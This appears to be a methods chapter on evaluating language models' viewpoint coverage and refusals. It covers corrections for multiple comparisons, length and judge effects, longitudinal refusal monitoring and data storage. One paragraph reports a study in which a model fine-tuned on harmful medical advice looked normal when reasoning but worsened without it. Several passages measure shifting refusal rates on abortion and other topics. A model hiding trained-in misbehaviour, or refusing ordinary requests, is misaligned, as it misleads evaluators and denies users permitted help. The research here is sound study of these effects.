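Comparing many models produces false alarms. Eight models make 28 pairs, and if no two models differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" gap at the usual .05 level would be 76 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Gemma's p-value in OvertonBench was .016, and it was one of eight, so the corrected value is .13, which is not significant. o4-mini's lead on the political questions also loses significance under this correction. The party distances in the Swedish study lost significance after correction too. A researcher who cares most about one comparison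 should name it before collecting the data, because a single planned test needs no correction.

### Length

Every score reflects both the model and the method used to measure it. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose borrowing a design from psychology, in which researchers measure the same trait in several ways. Evaluators would then attribute to the model only the results that persist across methods. The paper offers no new data, but the idea suits rankings, which can change with reply length, the judge, the issues and the settings.

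A longer reply has room for more positions. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) includes a check for the effect of length that other researchers can copy. Two models gave concise, default and detailed answers to 406 medical cases. The median answer length grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max, and both models' scores rose with length. The researchers used this relationship to adjust the scores of all ten models in the study, but they warn that the adjustment doesn't remove the influence of length, because it is based on only two models.

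Adjusting coverage for length also takes credit away from a model that writes more because it describes more positions, even though the study is meant to measure that breadth. It is better to report coverage both at the default length, which is what users see, and with every model limited to, say, 200 words. If a model leads only at the default length, its advantage comes from writing more.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that OvertonBench's score always improves as a response adds perspectives, even though longer responses are harder to read and adding one group's view may lower another group's approval. This objection applies less to the human ratings, which can already fall when a response gives more space to views other than the rater's.

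### Judges

The choice of judge model can matter more than the number of replies. Messing had three judges rate the safety of 141 replies from four leading models. Differences between the judges, including how they treated particular replies and instruction wordings, accounted for 73 percent of the variance in the average score. Instruction wording alone accounted for less than 0.5 percent.

More data can make the problem worse by narrowing the confidence interval around one judge's tendencies. In a test on comparisons of chatbot replies, Messing calculated 95 percent intervals from one judge with one set of instructions. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78 percent of these intervals contained the average verdict across all the judges and instructions. In the safety study, using three judges and three sets of instructions would cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost.

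Reporting results under each judge therefore matters for rankings too, and the researcher should choose the judges before seeing any results. Fu and colleagues repeated one of their tests with two other scoring models and a stricter threshold, and their trained models stayed ahead. But their gaps were large (41.3 against 23.2 in one check), and adjacent models in a ranking are seldom so far apart.

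### Issues, settings and refusals

Rankings also depend on which issues are tested. On OvertonBench, o4-mini scored highest on the political questions and second lowest on the others. Researchers can check for this by recalculating the ranking with one topic left out at a time. If dropping housing reverses the order of two models, the study should report the topics separately. When several questions share a topic, researchers should cluster the standard errors by topic, because a model's scores on five questions about tourist lets are not independent.

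Default settings can hide differences between models. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Nobody has shown that hedging on political questions depends on reasoning in this way, but researchers can test this by rerunning some of the questions with one setting changed at a time.

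How refusals are scored can also change how models rank. Timoneda measured how far each model's position on abortion shifted per step along a scale of the user's political identity. Among answers that took a position, DeepSeek shifted by 1.53 points and GPT-5.5 by 0.79. When refusals were counted as a neutral 5, DeepSeek's shift fell to 0.36 and GPT-5.5's only to 0.70, so GPT-5.5 seemed to adapt to its users more than DeepSeek did.

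Even a stable ranking doesn't explain why the models differ. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody assigns models to countries at random, so a gap between Chinese and American models might come from their training data or size as well as from the law. They get stronger evidence by changing one detail in prompts to the same model, such as whether a petition concerns China, another country or an invented place.

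### Monitoring refusals over time

Companies update models without changing their names. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. To tell such changes from noise, Kaplan recommends a *null test*, which compares two samples from an unchanged model. If coverage differs by 0.03 between two samples taken on the same day, a difference of 0.03 between May and June is not evidence that the model changed.

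Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that automatically looks for changes in refusals. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and added 20 that censors often target on the Chinese web. They matched these topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page. DeepSeek received the pages in English and Chinese. The researchers also ran the pages through OpenAI's filter for harmful text. In the summer of 2025, they repeated the requests every two weeks and checked the filter weekly.

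| System | Average share of pages refused | Pages refused in some rounds but not others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's filter | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 2.0% |

GPT-5's lower rate fits OpenAI's announcement that it would refuse less than earlier models. But 69.8 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length as a reason, compared with 5.2 percent of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models would have refused a little over 1 percent of the pages. Excluding them may be wrong, though, since GPT-4.1 often repeated longer pages. The rates also leave out replies that summarize or redact a page instead of repeating it, which Dai and colleagues describe as increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5. The fall in refusals therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 was more willing to discuss social issues.

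OpenAI had not announced the other changes that Dai and colleagues highlight. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5 and the filter showed no increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent soon after. These percentages are based on few pages, and GPT-5's increase came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

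The researchers then sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It openly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and failed to repeat it the other 12 times. It never refused a control page about skilled workers. But it refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds, so a single request per round can easily misclassify a page like this. The reruns are better evidence of a change for "Abortion", because a model that never repeats the page in 100 tries would have been unlikely to repeat it earlier by chance.

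Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase. Texas legislators passed a bill against distributing abortion pills that week, and the increase for Israel coincided with ceasefire negotiations over Gaza, but the researchers say they lack the evidence to link the refusals to these events. They say system updates or randomness might also explain such patterns. With 52 categories and five sets of results, some increases will coincide with the news by chance.

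More repeats would help, but they are expensive. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly monitoring would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in fees, and that enough repeats could raise this a hundredfold. A cheaper design would repeat a small random set of pages many times in every round, giving a baseline from before any change. Keeping the prompts fixed also avoids the problem with the two Future of Free Speech reports, where the prompts and models changed at the same time.

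### What to store

Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can collect another reply from it. Others can still check and extend the study if the researcher has kept:

- every prompt in full, including any system prompt, and the exact version of any text it quotes
- every reply in full, including blanks and error messages, with the time, the model's version name, the service used and all settings
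- the reference range and codebook in the versions the coders used
- the human labels, and the judge's name, instructions and raw output
- the code that calculated the scores

Storing full replies matters because the methods for classifying them change. Dai and colleagues needed an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases for GPT-5. If they had stored only "refused" or "answered", nobody could reclassify the old replies with a better method.

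The company may withdraw the judge as well. An open-weight judge avoids this problem because the researcher can keep a copy. Kaplan argues that a judge's blind spots mostly cancel out when it rates a model before and after a change, but this requires the same judge both times. If the judge has to change, the new one should rescore the stored replies.

It also helps to save one open-weight model and test it in every round. Its parameters can't change, so a lasting shift in its scores means that something in the procedure has changed. When a company announces that it will withdraw a model, the researcher should test the old and new models on the same days and include extra questions that later studies may need.

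### When every model omits the same position

Together, the models people use may express a wider range of viewpoints than any one of them does. Suppose three models each describe three of five positions on tourist lets. If they describe different ones, someone who consults all three may learn about all five. If they all describe the tax, the cap and no new rules, that person won't learn about either of the bans from them. To measure the combined range, the researcher pools the replies and counts the positions that at least one model expresses. In OvertonBench, pooling eight models gave a coverage of only 0.687.

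Yang and colleagues examined pooling in their August 2026 study of creative tasks. Their software represents each text as a point, with texts of similar meaning close together. Coverage is again the share of human texts that have a model text close enough in meaning. Here, "close enough" means within the typical distance between a human text and its 15th-nearest human neighbour. In the table, a "single model" is one of the five models at one of two temperatures.

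| Source of the texts | Uses for a rope | Lists of unrelated words | Harry Potter stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second group of people | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Average single model | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Best single model | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Mix of all models, same number of texts | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| All models pooled, ten times as many texts | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

For the same number of texts, a mix from all the models covered about as much as the best single model, or less. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mix, because half of its texts were generated at the lower temperature, at which every model covered less. But even ten times as many model texts covered less than one group of people. The models were especially likely to miss unusual texts. On the Harry Potter stories, the best model's coverage was 62 percent of the human figure overall, but 41 percent for the most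 unusual three-tenths.

These numbers are not estimates for political questions. There are far fewer possible policies on tourist lets than possible plots, so several models might easily name every policy. Most people use larger models than these five. The human stories came from a fan site and were not written in response to the models' prompt, so part of that gap may reflect the difference in task. The measure could also overstate coverage of political positions. An essay for a ban and an essay against it share much of their vocabulary, so the software might place them close together and count one as covering the other.

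The tendency to miss what only a few people write is more likely to carry over, because minority positions may also be rare in the models' training text. A researcher could test this by replacing the distances with coded positions and keeping the rest of the design.

Switching models probably helps more with refusals than with omissions. Dai and colleagues found little overlap between the subjects that different models refused most. In the Oversight Board's study, two models wrote all the critical material that others often refused. But the ten models in IssueBench had nearly identical leanings. A study of tourist lets should therefore report how many models mention each position and, if usage figures exist, what share of users those models reach.
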